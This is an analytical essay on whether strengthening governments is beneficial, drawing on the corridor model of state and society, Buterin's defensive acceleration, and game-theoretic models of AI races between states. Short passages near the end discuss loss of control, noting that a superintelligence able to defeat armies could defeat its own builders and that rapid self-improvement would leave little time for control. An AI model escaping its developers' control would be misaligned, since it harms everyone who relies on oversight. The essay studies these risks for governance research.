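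An extreme case of bad aims is a leader who enjoys cruelty or cares about nobody else. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) notes that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the worst catastrophes in history, and warns that such people could do far more damage with transformative AI. It recommends developing tests of malevolence that people cannot cheat, which could help keep malevolent people out of power. Such tests would not address the risk from two ordinary leaders who distrust each other.

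Strengthening the state with better aims can make bad interaction between states worse, because the other side may race harder in response. In a forum discussion of Vaintrob's essay, one commenter was more hopeful about targeted work, such as picking a side in a contest between great powers, than about helping everyone. Vaintrob's formula supports this if one side has better aims. But a funder worried about bad interaction would rather pay for things both sides can use to reach and check an agreement.

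Deciding whether to strengthen a state also requires a guess about its future aims. A tax office or a surveillance system can last for decades, while a government's aims may change at the next election or succession. Suppose a state has a 70% chance of keeping an alignment of +0.3 while the new capacity lasts, and a 30% chance of falling to −0.7. Its expected alignment is then 0.21 − 0.21 = 0, so strengthening it does no good on average, even though its aims are good today.

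Vaintrob also suggested that better decisions may affect which institutions survive. If they help one country win an economic or military contest, that country's values may shape what comes after. She thought the effect could be enormous but so hard to predict that a reformer might get its direction wrong. A reader added that institutions with bad aims may have an advantage in such contests because they will consider methods that others rule out.

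### Disputes over the terms

The same reader objected that Vaintrob's graph showed decision quality but not power. Denmark's government may make better decisions on average than the American government, but American decisions affect the world far more. Vaintrob agreed that power is at least as important as decision quality. She had left it out because the field was mostly about decisions, and said she would add it as a third dimension. The reader would have preferred to replace decision quality with "institutional capabilities" in general.

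That broader term suits states better, since state capacity includes both choosing well and having the means to act. It also raises the stakes. A programme that improves a government's decisions by 10% and its power by 10% multiplies its effect by 1.21 (1.1 × 1.1), whether that effect is good or bad.

The reader also questioned which aims count, citing private US health insurers, which officially exist to keep patients well but often treat them badly to make money. Vaintrob replied that she meant an institution's actual aims, so getting an insurer to live up to its official mission would count as improving its alignment. By the same standard, a funder should judge a state's aims by its conduct rather than its constitution.

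Voting reform was harder to classify. Vaintrob called it value-neutral, because campaigners for better voting methods don't try to change what voters want. Someone who had advised the British government thought it clearly improved aims, because it brings officials closer to the public. The answer depends on whether a state's aims are its leaders' or its voters'. Vaintrob accepted that voters should count equally within a democracy, but thought they might still be too nationalistic or care too little about future people. A perfectly representative government could therefore score poorly on alignment, and two such governments could still race each other.

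### Whether better judgment improves aims and plans

The most important reply to the objection is that much of the harm governments do comes from mistakes. Aird and Shovelain accept part of this, which is why they rank intelligence above power. A well-meaning government with a bad plan may drop it once it understands the consequences.

In 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, Qureshi (2025) accepts that tools for forecasting, fact-checking and negotiation could help people with harmful goals, and that in an extreme case a group could use them to seize power. But Qureshi guesses that truly malicious actors are uncommon, and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding a situation, not seeing the consequences, or failing to find a solution that is better for everyone. Better tools would help with all three.

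Failing to find such a solution is a case of bad interaction, so competence might reduce the danger here. Qureshi cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that when leaders go to war instead of finding a less costly settlement, it is often because they struggle to share information or make promises the other side can rely on. AI systems that search for acceptable agreements, or check impartially that both sides are keeping one, could help with this, which would lower $c$ in the equation for the two rivals.

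This is a good argument for some tools, but it covers only part of state capacity. Negotiating skill may prevent a war, but better tax collection won't make a hostile state's promises more credible, and it may fund an army that alarms the other side. Qureshi's guess about malice also leaves out a large middle ground. A government can do terrible harm without wanting to hurt anyone, because it puts its own survival or nation first. Better forecasts would help such a government pursue those priorities without necessarily changing them.

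Qureshi also points out that the most powerful actors will get better technology first by default, and suggests making the tools widely available so that no single group gains a dangerous advantage. This would help prevent a power grab, but it would also give the tools to more people with bad aims, so a funder would have to consider each tool separately, as Qureshi recommends.

Vaintrob considered whether better decision-making might improve aims as well as plans. She found no clear argument that it would in general, and compared the question to the orthogonality thesis in AI, the idea that AI systems will not necessarily converge on similar goals as they become more intelligent. A reader suggested two ways that better decision-making might improve aims. A more coherent institution may follow its official mandate more closely, and a more transparent one may have less corruption. Both seem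 plausible for a government with a good mandate, but following a bad mandate more closely would do more harm.

Vaintrob doubted that well-meaning institutions would be the first to adopt better tools, because she knew of harmful institutions that were efficient and quick to use new technology, and of kind ones that were slow. Another reader replied that tools spread through professional networks, so even a public tool may mostly reach well-intentioned people, and gave the forecasting site Metaculus as an example. Vaintrob called this a really good point. The argument is less reassuring about states, whose intelligence services look for useful methods wherever they appear.

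Many of these replies would matter less if changing a government's aims were easy, because reformers could then do that first. A commenter on Aird and Shovelain's framework suspected that benevolence is the hardest of the three qualities to increase. The adviser to the British government, however, reported that shifting the government's aims was fairly easy. But one adviser's success in a democracy, on subjects such as assessing major risks, is weak evidence that it would be easy to change a dictatorship's aims or end a rivalry.

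### Comparisons with economic growth and AI development

Another commenter compared value-neutral improvement to economic growth. If even a well-run government is only slightly good for the long-term future, or neutral, and most other institutions are slightly bad for it, making them all more effective would have roughly the same effect as faster growth or technological progress. People would get more of everything they pursue, including cures, weapons and advanced AI. Someone who thinks growth is good for the long-term future can accept this comparison and still support such improvement, but anyone who thinks the world needs more time to prepare for advanced AI has a reason to be wary of it.

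The government adviser thought this view undervalued good government. Skilled diplomacy can prevent wars, and badly managed ministries can cause a financial crisis and long instability. He also noted that a government contains many smaller institutions, so a reformer can choose which ones to help. His examples are strongest against the claim that a well-run government is neutral, but they don't show that a funder should strengthen every government. His advice to choose among institutions itself departs from value neutrality.

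The harshest version of the objection came in a comment on a forum post that urged effective altruists to work on state capacity. The post's author had spent a decade trying to improve government and described California's years of struggle to build a high-speed railway and a water tunnel. The commenter replied that improving state capacity without making sure the state is aligned with human values is "just as bad" as making AI more capable without aligning it. The commenter had lost much of their confidence that even liberal democracies are aligned. When someone else joked that attempts to align a whole state have an ugly history, the commenter answered that this was an even stronger reason not to build up states.

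As the comparison suggests, ability doesn't guarantee good aims, and adding ability in the hope that good aims will follow is risky. But a developer can decide not to build a more capable AI system until someone knows how to align it, whereas states already exist, have armies, and will keep making decisions about AI while reformers wait. Even a badly governed state is also somewhat less single-minded than the AI system in the comparison, as long as its rulers depend on people who can refuse to cooperate.

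"Just as bad" also leaves out what the capacity is for. A government that takes ten years instead of thirty to build a railway has become more capable, but its rivals have little reason to feel threatened. In a comment on Aird and Shovelain's essay, Shulman favoured practices, such as rigorous science, that give more power to people who are right or have better solutions, over resources that serve any purpose equally well.

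## The view that the kind of capacity and the checks on it decide the matter

Whether greater capacity is good or bad may depend on what kind it is. Carl Shulman, the longtermist researcher whose comment favoured rigorous science over more flexible resources, pointed out that some kinds of power limit how people can use them. Reproducible science gives prestige to researchers whose results hold up, but its norms make it hard for a famous scientist to use that prestige to promote a false finding. Elections give politicians power and push them to use it in ways voters approve of. The charity evaluator GiveWell may influence a lot of donations, but most of its audience would not follow it to a charity that had failed a good randomised trial.

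Shulman called such things asymmetric tools. He thought altruists should pay special attention to them because selfish people have more use for flexible power. A reader concluded that one could build institutions that specifically help anyone do good, instead of looking for good people to empower.

Asymmetric capacities are a partial exception to Vaintrob's formula because they serve some aims better than others. An audit office that publishes its findings helps a government cut waste but makes it harder for that government to hide its spending, whereas a larger secret police force has no such built-in limit.

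Another commenter suggested asking how much easier a tool is to use for good than for harm, how likely it is to spread from good users to bad ones, and whether the first people to get it can contain it. A method for finding software flaws does badly on all three, because attackers need it as much as defenders do and it is easy to copy.

Asymmetric tools still only encourage the behaviour they reward. If voters want their country to beat a rival to advanced AI, elections will push leaders to race. A ruler can also take over an electoral commission or an audit office, so it matters whether anyone outside the government is strong enough to defend these bodies.

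### The narrow corridor

*The Narrow Corridor* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2019) is the best-known account of how such checks survive. It begins with Gilgamesh, a king in Sumerian legend who built a magnificent city and abused its people. The gods made him a double, Enkidu, to hold him in check, but the two became friends and worked together. Acemoglu and Robinson take this as a warning about checks and balances that come from above, and argue that ordinary people must be able to constrain the state themselves.

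Acemoglu and Robinson's model places each country on two axes, the power of the state and the power of society. State power combines the power of political and economic elites with the capacity of state institutions. Society's power is people's ability to act together and restrain those above them. They call the state "Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's book, and describe three outcomes.

If society starts out much stronger than the state, it stops a central state from forming, and the result is an Absent Leviathan. In Lebanon, religious communities share power in a way that lets each veto what the others want. The communities provide health care and electricity, and Hezbollah has its own army. Parliament met 21 times between June 2009 and 2014. When the main landfill closed in July 2015, rubbish piled up in Beirut and the government did nothing. Lebanon has plenty of educated people who could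 build a capable state, but each community fears that another would capture it. This fear is a form of the dual-use objection, and the piles of rubbish were one result of acting on it.

If the state starts out much stronger than society, the result is a Despotic Leviathan, such as China. The rulers work to weaken society further, so the gap grows. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore don't expect China to become a democracy simply by getting richer.

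Between these lies the corridor, where the two sides are roughly balanced and a Shackled Leviathan can develop, as in the United States and Britain. When the state takes on more, people organise to control it. Because they believe they can control it, they trust it, cooperate with it and let it grow. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. (It has nothing to do with Mann's Red Queen.)

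This is why freedom can last when the state and society both gain power, but not when only one does. If a state gains new ways to tax and watch people while unions, newspapers and voters' groups stay as they were, society will be less able to refuse the state's next demand. If only society gains power, the state may become unable to keep order or protect anyone's rights. There is also no corridor where both sides are very weak, because each needs some basic abilities first. A funder who cares about freedom therefore cannot always avoid strengthening the state.

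A strong society isn't necessarily fair. James Madison had to concede the US Bill of Rights because many Americans distrusted the new federal government. But the founders applied it only to federal laws to satisfy Southern elites who wanted to protect slavery, and this left the states free to abuse black Americans.

### Why balance builds capacity

Three years later, Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. The rulers have capacity $s$ and society has capacity $x$, each between 0 and 1. The two sides fight over the country's income and the winner takes everything. Luck plays a part, so the rulers win with probability $H(s-x)$, which rises with their lead. Each side decides how much to invest in capacity by comparing the gain with the cost. For the rulers, the best level of investment $i$ normally satisfies

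$$h(s-x) = c'(i) + \max\{0,\ \gamma - s\}$$

The left side is how much a little more capacity would raise their chance of winning. On the right, $c'(i)$ is the cost of investing a little more, and the last term is an extra cost that applies when capacity is below a threshold $\gamma$, because starting from nothing is expensive. A new tax office, for example, must train, pay and supervise its staff before it can collect much. Capacity also wears out, so it grows only if investment more than replaces what is lost. Society faces the same kind of equation.

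Extra capacity improves a side's chance of winning most when the two sides are evenly matched. Suppose, using invented numbers, that luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the sides are equal, another 0.1 of capacity raises the rulers' chance of winning from 50% to about 63%. If the rulers already lead by 0.6, it raises their chance only from about 98% to 99%. Society, trailing by 0.6, would gain about 2.5 percentage points from the same increase. With so little to gain, the side that is behind stops investing and its capacity declines.

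Countries can settle into three stable outcomes, which Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate with European history:

| | Rulers' capacity | Society's capacity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak state | 0 | Between γ and 1 | Montenegro |
| Despotic state | Between γ and 1 | 0 | Prussia |
| Inclusive state | 1 | 1 | Switzerland |

The inclusive state, which corresponds to the Shackled Leviathan, ends up with the most capacity. Despots who have already beaten society have less reason to keep building state capacity.

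Military threats can also have opposite effects in different countries. The threat from the Habsburgs led the Swiss cantons, which had popular assemblies and a tradition of swearing oaths to one another, to form a stronger union. In Prussia, the Thirty Years War helped the ruler escape the control of the Estates, the assemblies that had to approve taxes. In 1653 they granted him a large sum in taxes and the right to collect it himself. Once he had his own tax collectors, he began taxing without the Estates' consent and had leading opponents intimidated or arrested. Montenegro fought the Ottomans continually, but its clans refused to accept a state and revolted when Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853.

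So the funder's 10% could bring a weak state into the corridor and push a balanced one out of it, even if both governments had equally good aims.

### Whether the corridor model can predict anything

Acemoglu and Robinson make some testable predictions. For example, if two countries have equally strong societies and their states receive the same boost, the one with the stronger state is more likely to become despotic. Testing this properly would require a measure of society's power as careful as Hanson and Sigman's measure of state capacity. Acemoglu and Robinson instead compare three countries whose histories were already known.

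The evidence that inclusive states have more capacity is also thin. Acemoglu and Robinson estimate that in 1860 taxes took about 10% of national income in Switzerland and 5% in Prussia. But the available Swiss figure is 1.8%, and it covers only the central government. They had no historical totals for the cantons, so they inferred a much higher total partly from the ratio of local to federal taxes in 1965 and 2018.

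Singapore is hard to fit into the model because it combines high capacity with long one-party rule. India is also hard to fit, for a different reason. Robinson told Prospect that its long history of participation and assemblies looked like a promising start, and he suggested caste as a reason the corridor process never got going. That may be right, but caste isn't one of the model's two axes, and if a new factor can explain each exception, the model becomes hard to refute. *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive* (Dixit, 2021), a review of the book, argues that the theory needs to unpack "state" and "society" and deal with counterexamples.

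In the model, if both sides care enough about the future, every country ends up inclusive rather than weak or despotic, wherever it starts. The warning about falling out of the corridor therefore depends on people being fairly impatient.

For now the model explains past events better than it forecasts future ones. It gives a funder good reasons to ask who could resist a government before strengthening it, but it can't show how close a particular country is to the edge.

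### How advanced AI could upset the balance

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply the corridor to AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. (Justin Bullock is not the Bullock who wrote *Radical Optionality* with Winter.) They expect such AI to affect governments through officials' decisions, the structure of agencies, and the ways citizens tell the government what they want.

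AI could make many official decisions faster and more fairly. The US tax authority audits many poor people who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for its old software to process. Better AI could examine the complicated returns of the rich. But AI could also enforce every rule to the letter. Human drivers often roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, and Tesla's driving software learned the habit from them, which led to a recall in 2022. Many laws are tolerable only because officials use discretion, and a state that can detect every violation may become oppressive without passing any new laws.

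One AI system running many copies of itself could replace an agency's hierarchy of offices. Control would then pass to very few people unless somebody deliberately builds in ways for others to take part. Bullock and colleagues think this may be the most important of the administrative dangers they list. Human officials also have loyalties and can face punishment, and it is unclear what would serve the same purpose for an AI system.

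"Digital twins", programs that have learned individual people's political preferences, could increase or reduce citizens' influence. They might speak for people in consultations those people have no time to attend, which could make society more powerful if the twins were accurate. But a misaligned system could distort what citizens want, and people who leave politics to software may lose a meaningful role in it.

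A society can leave the corridor in two ways. Governments could use AI to watch and control people until society can no longer resist, or individuals, companies and criminals could adopt AI so much faster than governments that the state can no longer govern. Two years earlier, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Hammond had predicted that AI would weaken liberal governments on net, because it would spread much faster through the private sector and constitutional rights would limit what governments could do with it. He also warned that governments would be tempted to impose totalitarian controls as soon as they saw AI as a threat to their sovereignty. If so, a state that is too weak could later become despotic, which is a reason to give it some carefully limited abilities early.

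Hammond also expected the most extreme monitoring to move to private firms. The US constitution bars the state from forcing people to incriminate themselves, but an employer could secretly analyse a recording of a worker's face for signs of lying. Having only two axes is a weakness here, because the employer belongs to "society" but its new power makes most people less free. AI companies are also hard to place, since they can resist a government without answering to the public.

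To stay in the corridor, Bullock and colleagues would use AI in government while strengthening the means of controlling it. They recommend:

- privacy technology that lets an agency check one fact about a person without seeing the rest of their data
- research into how AI systems reach their decisions
- agencies in which people keep the final judgment and elected officials oversee the AI systems
- large-scale online consultation, with safeguards against manipulation
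- planning for future scenarios and trying out new institutions locally

The paper praises Community Notes, the system for adding corrections to posts on X. It gives more weight to a note if its supporters come from different ends of the political spectrum, and anyone can inspect the algorithm. This is an asymmetric tool in Shulman's sense, because a faction has trouble using it to promote its own claims. The main problem with the recommendations is that most need the government's cooperation. Rulers who want to escape control have little reason to adopt them, and the paper doesn't explain who would force them to.

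### Whether society can keep up

History gives little reason to expect society to gain power nearly as quickly as a police force could buy AI surveillance. Charles Tilly found that mass politics took hold on a national scale in Britain between 1758 and 1833. Even a fast campaign can take many years. The suffragettes founded their union in 1903, and the first British women got the vote in parliamentary elections in 1918.

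The 2022 model also suggests that it matters how quickly the state gains capacity. After a small gain, the two sides remain close and society has a strong incentive to respond, but after a large, sudden gain, society may be so far behind that further effort seems pointless. A gradual improvement in government may therefore be safer than a sudden one of the same size.

Workers could also lose the power to strike as AI replaces them. Bullock and colleagues cite an argument that factory employment helped democracy because it made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. But AI could help citizens organise, read government budgets and challenge decisions in court, and nobody knows which effect will be larger.

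Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that anyone can engineer liberty. They contrast the suffragettes with the United Arab Emirates, whose rulers set up a Gender Balance Council that gave all its 2018 awards to men. But they think leaders and new coalitions can change a country's path. A funder can help people who are already organising, but probably can't create a vigilant society.

### Favouring defensive technology

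Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, applies similar reasoning to technologies instead of institutions. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27* presented his original 2023 essay as an alternative to giving governments control of AI to protect people. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) develops the idea, which he calls "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack, provided they don't require giving more power to a central authority. His examples include air filters, early detection of viruses in wastewater, and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from public instructions.

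Buterin thinks that defence and decentralization support each other. He argues that free communities can look after themselves when defence is easy, but that when attack is easy, people live in danger until someone takes power as their protector and never gives it up. He is wary of centralized protection such as Bostrom's surveillance tags because central authorities are often dangerous themselves. For example, he blames the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. He also doesn't want to slow technology down in general, because delay does great harm and whoever secretly breaks the rules will get ahead.

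Building defensive technology has a clear advantage over choosing which governments to strengthen, because nobody has to assume that the people in charge are good. An air filter protects people whatever their government wants. But some defences also make aggression safer. A country that could block any retaliation, for instance, would have less to fear from starting a war.

The objection Buterin found most convincing is that there may not be enough time. If superintelligence is only five years away, the world can't build all these defences in time and will also have to slow the dangerous work. He therefore supports making people legally liable for harm their AI causes. He would consider extending liability to the owners of any equipment an AI hacks into, which would give them a reason to secure it. But he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments would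 by default exempt their own armed forces from safety rules.

If liability isn't enough, Buterin would give the world a way to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, approved them every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so the bodies could shut down everyone's chips but could not keep only their own side's running. However, it would take capable states to impose such a rule on chipmakers, so even a plan designed to avoid central power depends on governments.

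### Rivalry between states

The corridor model contains only one state, with war as an outside shock, so it does not show how a free and capable country will treat its neighbours. The United States and Britain, the book's examples of shackled states, both built nuclear weapons.

Bullock and colleagues mention competition between countries mainly as an extra pressure on the corridor. They also write that AGI could greatly strengthen both authoritarian and democratic states, and that part of the challenge is keeping democracies ahead. A government could follow that advice and respect every check on its power at home while still racing other countries to develop AI.

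Scholars of international relations use similar contest models. If the two players are rival states instead of rulers and society, the same reasoning suggests that they will invest most when they are evenly matched. The kind of competition that helps keep rulers under control at home could therefore be an arms race when it takes place between two countries developing advanced AI.

Domestic checks are therefore a better answer to power concentration than to racing. Elections make leaders answer to their own citizens, but people abroad who share the risk have no vote. Voters might restrain a reckless government, but they might also punish one that seemed to be losing the race. Buterin's chips address rivalry more directly, because no country could keep its own machines running while its rivals' stopped, but the rivals would first have to agree to install them.

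## Whether stronger states race harder

When two rivals both become more competent, their rivalry may become more or less dangerous, depending in large part on which of them gains more. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), the first formal model of developers giving up safety to win a race for AI.

### How a lead buys safety

Each team in the model has a fixed capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability $s$. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and $1 - e$ if a rival's AI works, where $e$ is the team's enmity toward its rivals. A team with $e = 0$ doesn't mind whose AI works, while a team with $e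 = 1$ thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$. It would then win, but its AI would work with a probability of only about $s - \Delta$. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is $s(1 - e)$. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as

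$$s - \Delta \le s(1 - e), \quad \text{that is,} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of $\Delta / e$, capped at 1.

| Leader's lead | Chance of disaster if enmity is 1 | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

In this model, the leader always wins, but it can take few precautions when the follower is close behind. The risk therefore falls when the leader gets stronger, rises when the follower does, and stays the same when both gain the same amount. In the illustrative equation for two well-meaning rivals, by contrast, the damage grew whenever both became stronger.

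But the funder's 10% is a percentage gain, so giving it to both teams widens the leader's advantage. If the teams start at 1.0 and 0.8 with enmity at 1, a 10% gain takes them to 1.1 and 0.88. The lead grows from 0.2 to 0.22, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 78%. If the programme instead helps the weaker government more, raising the leader by 5% and the follower by 15%, they end up at 1.05 and 0.92, and the chance of disaster rises to 87%.

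These numbers measure skill at building AI, which is much narrower than state capacity. A government that gets better at running hospitals doesn't gain ground in the AI race. The result also concerns only accidents. In this model, a dictatorship that is far ahead takes as much care as a democracy with the same lead and enmity, but the model doesn't cover what either would do with an AI that works.

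### Information, enmity and the number of rivals

A more capable government may know more about its rival's AI programme. One might expect this to calm a race. To find out, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and some maximum equally likely. A high maximum means that skill matters more than risk-taking, because dropping every precaution is worth only one unit of capability. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

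| What each team knows | Maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | Maximum capability 1, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 42% |

A race between two teams is safest when neither knows how strong either team is. Each would win half the time anyway, so cutting corners risks a lot for a small gain in its chances. If teams know only their own strength, they cut corners when they are weak. If they also know their rival's, they cut corners when the two are closely matched, even if both are strong. Better intelligence about a rival can therefore raise the risk between bitter enemies and lower it between milder ones.

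Reducing enmity never raises the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Competent diplomats could help with all of these, which is a reason to want some kinds of state capacity even during a race.

More teams usually mean more danger. If every team knows the others' capabilities, and maximum capability and enmity are both 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The effect can reverse when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others. The danger of adding teams counts against strengthening every government at once, since doing so might turn a few middle powers into serious competitors. A 10% improvement would still leave most countries far from being serious competitors.

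### Luck and desperate followers

The stronger team can't lose in that model, which is unrealistic because research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, gave the weaker state a chance. If $k$ is a state's capability minus its safety, state $i$ beats state $j$ with probability

$$\frac{\exp(m k_i)}{\exp(m k_i) + \exp(m k_j)}$$

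where $m$ measures how decisive a small advantage is. With an advantage of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if $m$ is 1 and 98% of the time if $m$ is 20. As $m$ grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches $\Delta / e$, as in the older model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. The three researchers think races become more decisive as the technology gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were far more certain that a bomb would work. Secrecy and spending rose, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project took up 0.4% of US GDP.

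Luck also changes whether information makes a race safer. When rivals can see each other's capabilities, some discover that they are far apart and ease off, while others discover that they are close and drop their precautions. This openness makes races more dangerous overall when decisiveness is high and safer when it is lower, with the switch at $m = 6$ in one simulated case. A government that gets better at watching its rivals may therefore make a race safer early on but more dangerous near the end.

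Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered a race in which the eventual loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state then takes less care, because some of the benefit of its caution goes to its rival. They also assumed that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, partly because research on war finds that democracies try harder to limit casualties. In their model, a democracy takes less care against an autocracy than against another democracy, so its greater concern about disasters only partly offsets the pressure of a race.

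A follower may also deploy a dangerous system out of desperation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they have learned to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower waits until it has caught up. In that case, strengthening it raises the risk, which agrees with Armstrong and colleagues. But if hostility is high and the follower is already fairly close, it gambles on a system it doesn't fully understand. Helping it catch up then lowers the shared risk because it no longer needs to gamble.

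In the same model, Stafford and colleagues find that safety research can do less good, or even increase risk, when states are not already deploying the riskiest systems, because states may deploy a system once it becomes safer. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, so both governments leave it alone. If researchers cut the chance to 10% and one government then deploys the system, the risk to the world rises from zero to 10%. When states are already deploying the riskiest systems, making those systems safer has a more straightforward benefit.

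A leader can also get a follower to promise not to pursue a dangerous technology by sharing other discoveries in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes such a pact as self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps to it out of its own interest. When the rewards of winning are high, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and follower. A competent leader has more to offer in such a deal, a benefit of capacity that the simpler models leave out.

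To use any of this, a funder would have to know who is ahead, by how much, how hostile the rivals are and how decisive the race is. Nobody has measured these things for AI, and they determine whether helping a follower raises or lowers the risk.

### Whether a competent government would refuse to race

A government that understood the danger might refuse to race. Armstrong and colleagues mostly rule this out, because they treat a disaster as no worse than a rival's victory when enmity is at its highest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a disaster to be much worse than a rival's victory. It models two states deciding whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth $1 - W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs $C$,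 which can be more than 1. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

A simplified version shows how this changes a state's choice. Suppose the two states are equal, a state that races alone is sure to win, and only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. With $W = 1$, a shared pause gives each state an even chance of a safe win later, worth 0.5. Racing alone is worth $0.85 - 0.15C$, which is better than the pause only if $C$ is below about 2.3. A government that thinks catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good would therefore prefer to keep to the pause. If the loser also gets something, with $W = 0.7$, the threshold drops to about 1.3. But if the other state is already racing, pausing lets it win, and racing is better whatever the value of $C$.

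Roussel and colleagues also vary the gap between the states and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. They end up with four situations:

| Situation | What the states do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe seems so costly that racing gains them nothing |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each prefers a shared pause but fears pausing alone |
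| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader expects to win anyway, and the follower sees a small chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | They fear the rival's victory more than a catastrophe |

Preemption is most likely when the two states are nearly level. But a large gap doesn't guarantee safety, because in the subversion case a cautious leader faces a reckless follower.

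*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) goes further and argues that racing is self-defeating. It starts from the assumptions of those who want to race, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

If that is right, a rival will see an American project as a threat to its existence and will have a reason to attack the data centres before the project succeeds. The United States could avoid this danger only if the rival didn't understand what was happening, the project stayed secret, or the rival expected to win. A rival that didn't understand wouldn't be racing, so there would be no need to race it. A project of that size would be very hard to hide. A rival that expects to win must be close, which leaves no time for safety. Spying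 doesn't help, since a rival that can steal the models will keep up and one that can't may attack.

The same assumptions make losing control more dangerous. An AI that could defeat the world's armies could also defeat the army of the country that built it. It would probably have to improve very fast to gain such an advantage over every other AI system, which would leave little time to develop new ways of controlling it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

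Katzke and Futerman therefore reject the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if the other also holds back. In their example both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If $p$ is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

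$$10p > 2p + 1(1 - p)$$

which means that $p$ needs to be only a little over 11%. That makes cooperation look easy, but the answer depends heavily on the 2. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50% sure of its rival, and if it were worth more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough. People who favour racing believe that winning alone would be worth a great deal, so the choice of numbers already contains much of the dispute.

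Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a rational government races. The government believes there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the government holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If inspectors could cut the 20% risk to 5%, the government would do better to hold back. Competence helps here because it lets governments check promises of restraint.

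It is less clear that competence would help a government recognize that the race is a trap in the first place. Having an efficient tax office doesn't help a president judge which plans are wise. In Aird and Shovelain's terms, avoiding this race takes intelligence more than power, and a powerful government that misjudges the situation will race faster.

### The argument for a decisive lead

Aschenbrenner, who expects the US government to take over AI development, argued for a healthy US lead because the United States could use part of it for safety at the critical moment. This fits the oldest race model rather well. In that model, by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader puts each extra bit of lead into precautions until it is completely safe.

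*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rest of the case. Once AI systems do most AI research, progress could speed up so much that a small lead keeps growing. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of only months might decide the outcome. When China could see that it had lost, the United States would offer it a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hoped that democracies could turn their superiority into a lasting advantage. On this view, a pause is dangerous because it gives the lead to whichever government cares least about safety.

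Amadori and colleagues point out that the people who hold this view regard China as a serious contender and treat racing as the best available chance, without confidently predicting an American victory. They also assume that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it, and if that assumption is wrong, nobody wins.

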